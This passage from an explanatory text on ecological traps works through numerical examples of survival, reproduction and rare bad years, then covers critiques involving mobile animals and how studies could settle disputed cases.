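A short study could mistake a good choice for a trap. Suppose a bird in one habitat raises 1 chick a year and has an 80% chance of surviving to breed again. Its expected lifetime total is 1/(1 − 0.80), or 5 chicks. In another habitat it raises only 0.7 chicks a year but has an 87% chance of surviving, for an expected total of 0.7/(1 − 0.87), or about 5.4. Birds that prefer the second habitat are choosing well, but a researcher who compared only chicks per year would find that they raised 30% fewer. Of the 45 papers that Robertson and Hutto reviewed, only one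 estimated both adult survival and reproduction.

Rare bad years can mislead in the same way. In one hypothetical habitat, a population grows by 20% in four years out of five and loses 70% of its members in the fifth, so over time it shrinks by about 9% a year. In a steadier habitat, a population grows by 5% in ordinary years and loses 10% in bad ones, so over time it grows by about 2% a year. If bad years come at random, a three-year study has a 51% chance of including none, and researchers would then conclude that animals in the steadier habitat had made a mistake.

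Animals may also leave a trap before it does much harm. In *Extending ecological trap theory to account for mobile animals in dynamic environments*, Stojanovic, Webb and colleagues criticise ecological trap theory for assuming that traps are permanent and that animals cannot escape them. Nomadic species move between the richest patches as conditions change, so one bad season at one site may be a poor measure of how well they do overall.

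The objection has more force for some cases than for others. A gannet that fails to raise a chick on fishery waste can survive and breed again, but a mayfly that has laid her only eggs on asphalt cannot, and neither can a young quoll that dies from eating its first toad. Mensah and colleagues accept that human-caused change can make cues unreliable and do real harm. Their neutral starting assumption also needs care, because a study too small to detect a loss would not refute it even if it were false.

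To settle a disputed case, researchers would need to follow individuals that made each choice and record their lifetime survival and breeding, over enough years to include unusual ones. Where possible, they should assign animals to the options at random, since healthier animals may choose differently. For mobile species, they would need to track the animals rather than watch a site. Longer studies would not always show that the animals chose well, however. A researcher who began following the Nevada checkerspots in 1980 and stopped in 2004 would have found that laying eggs on plantain benefited them.
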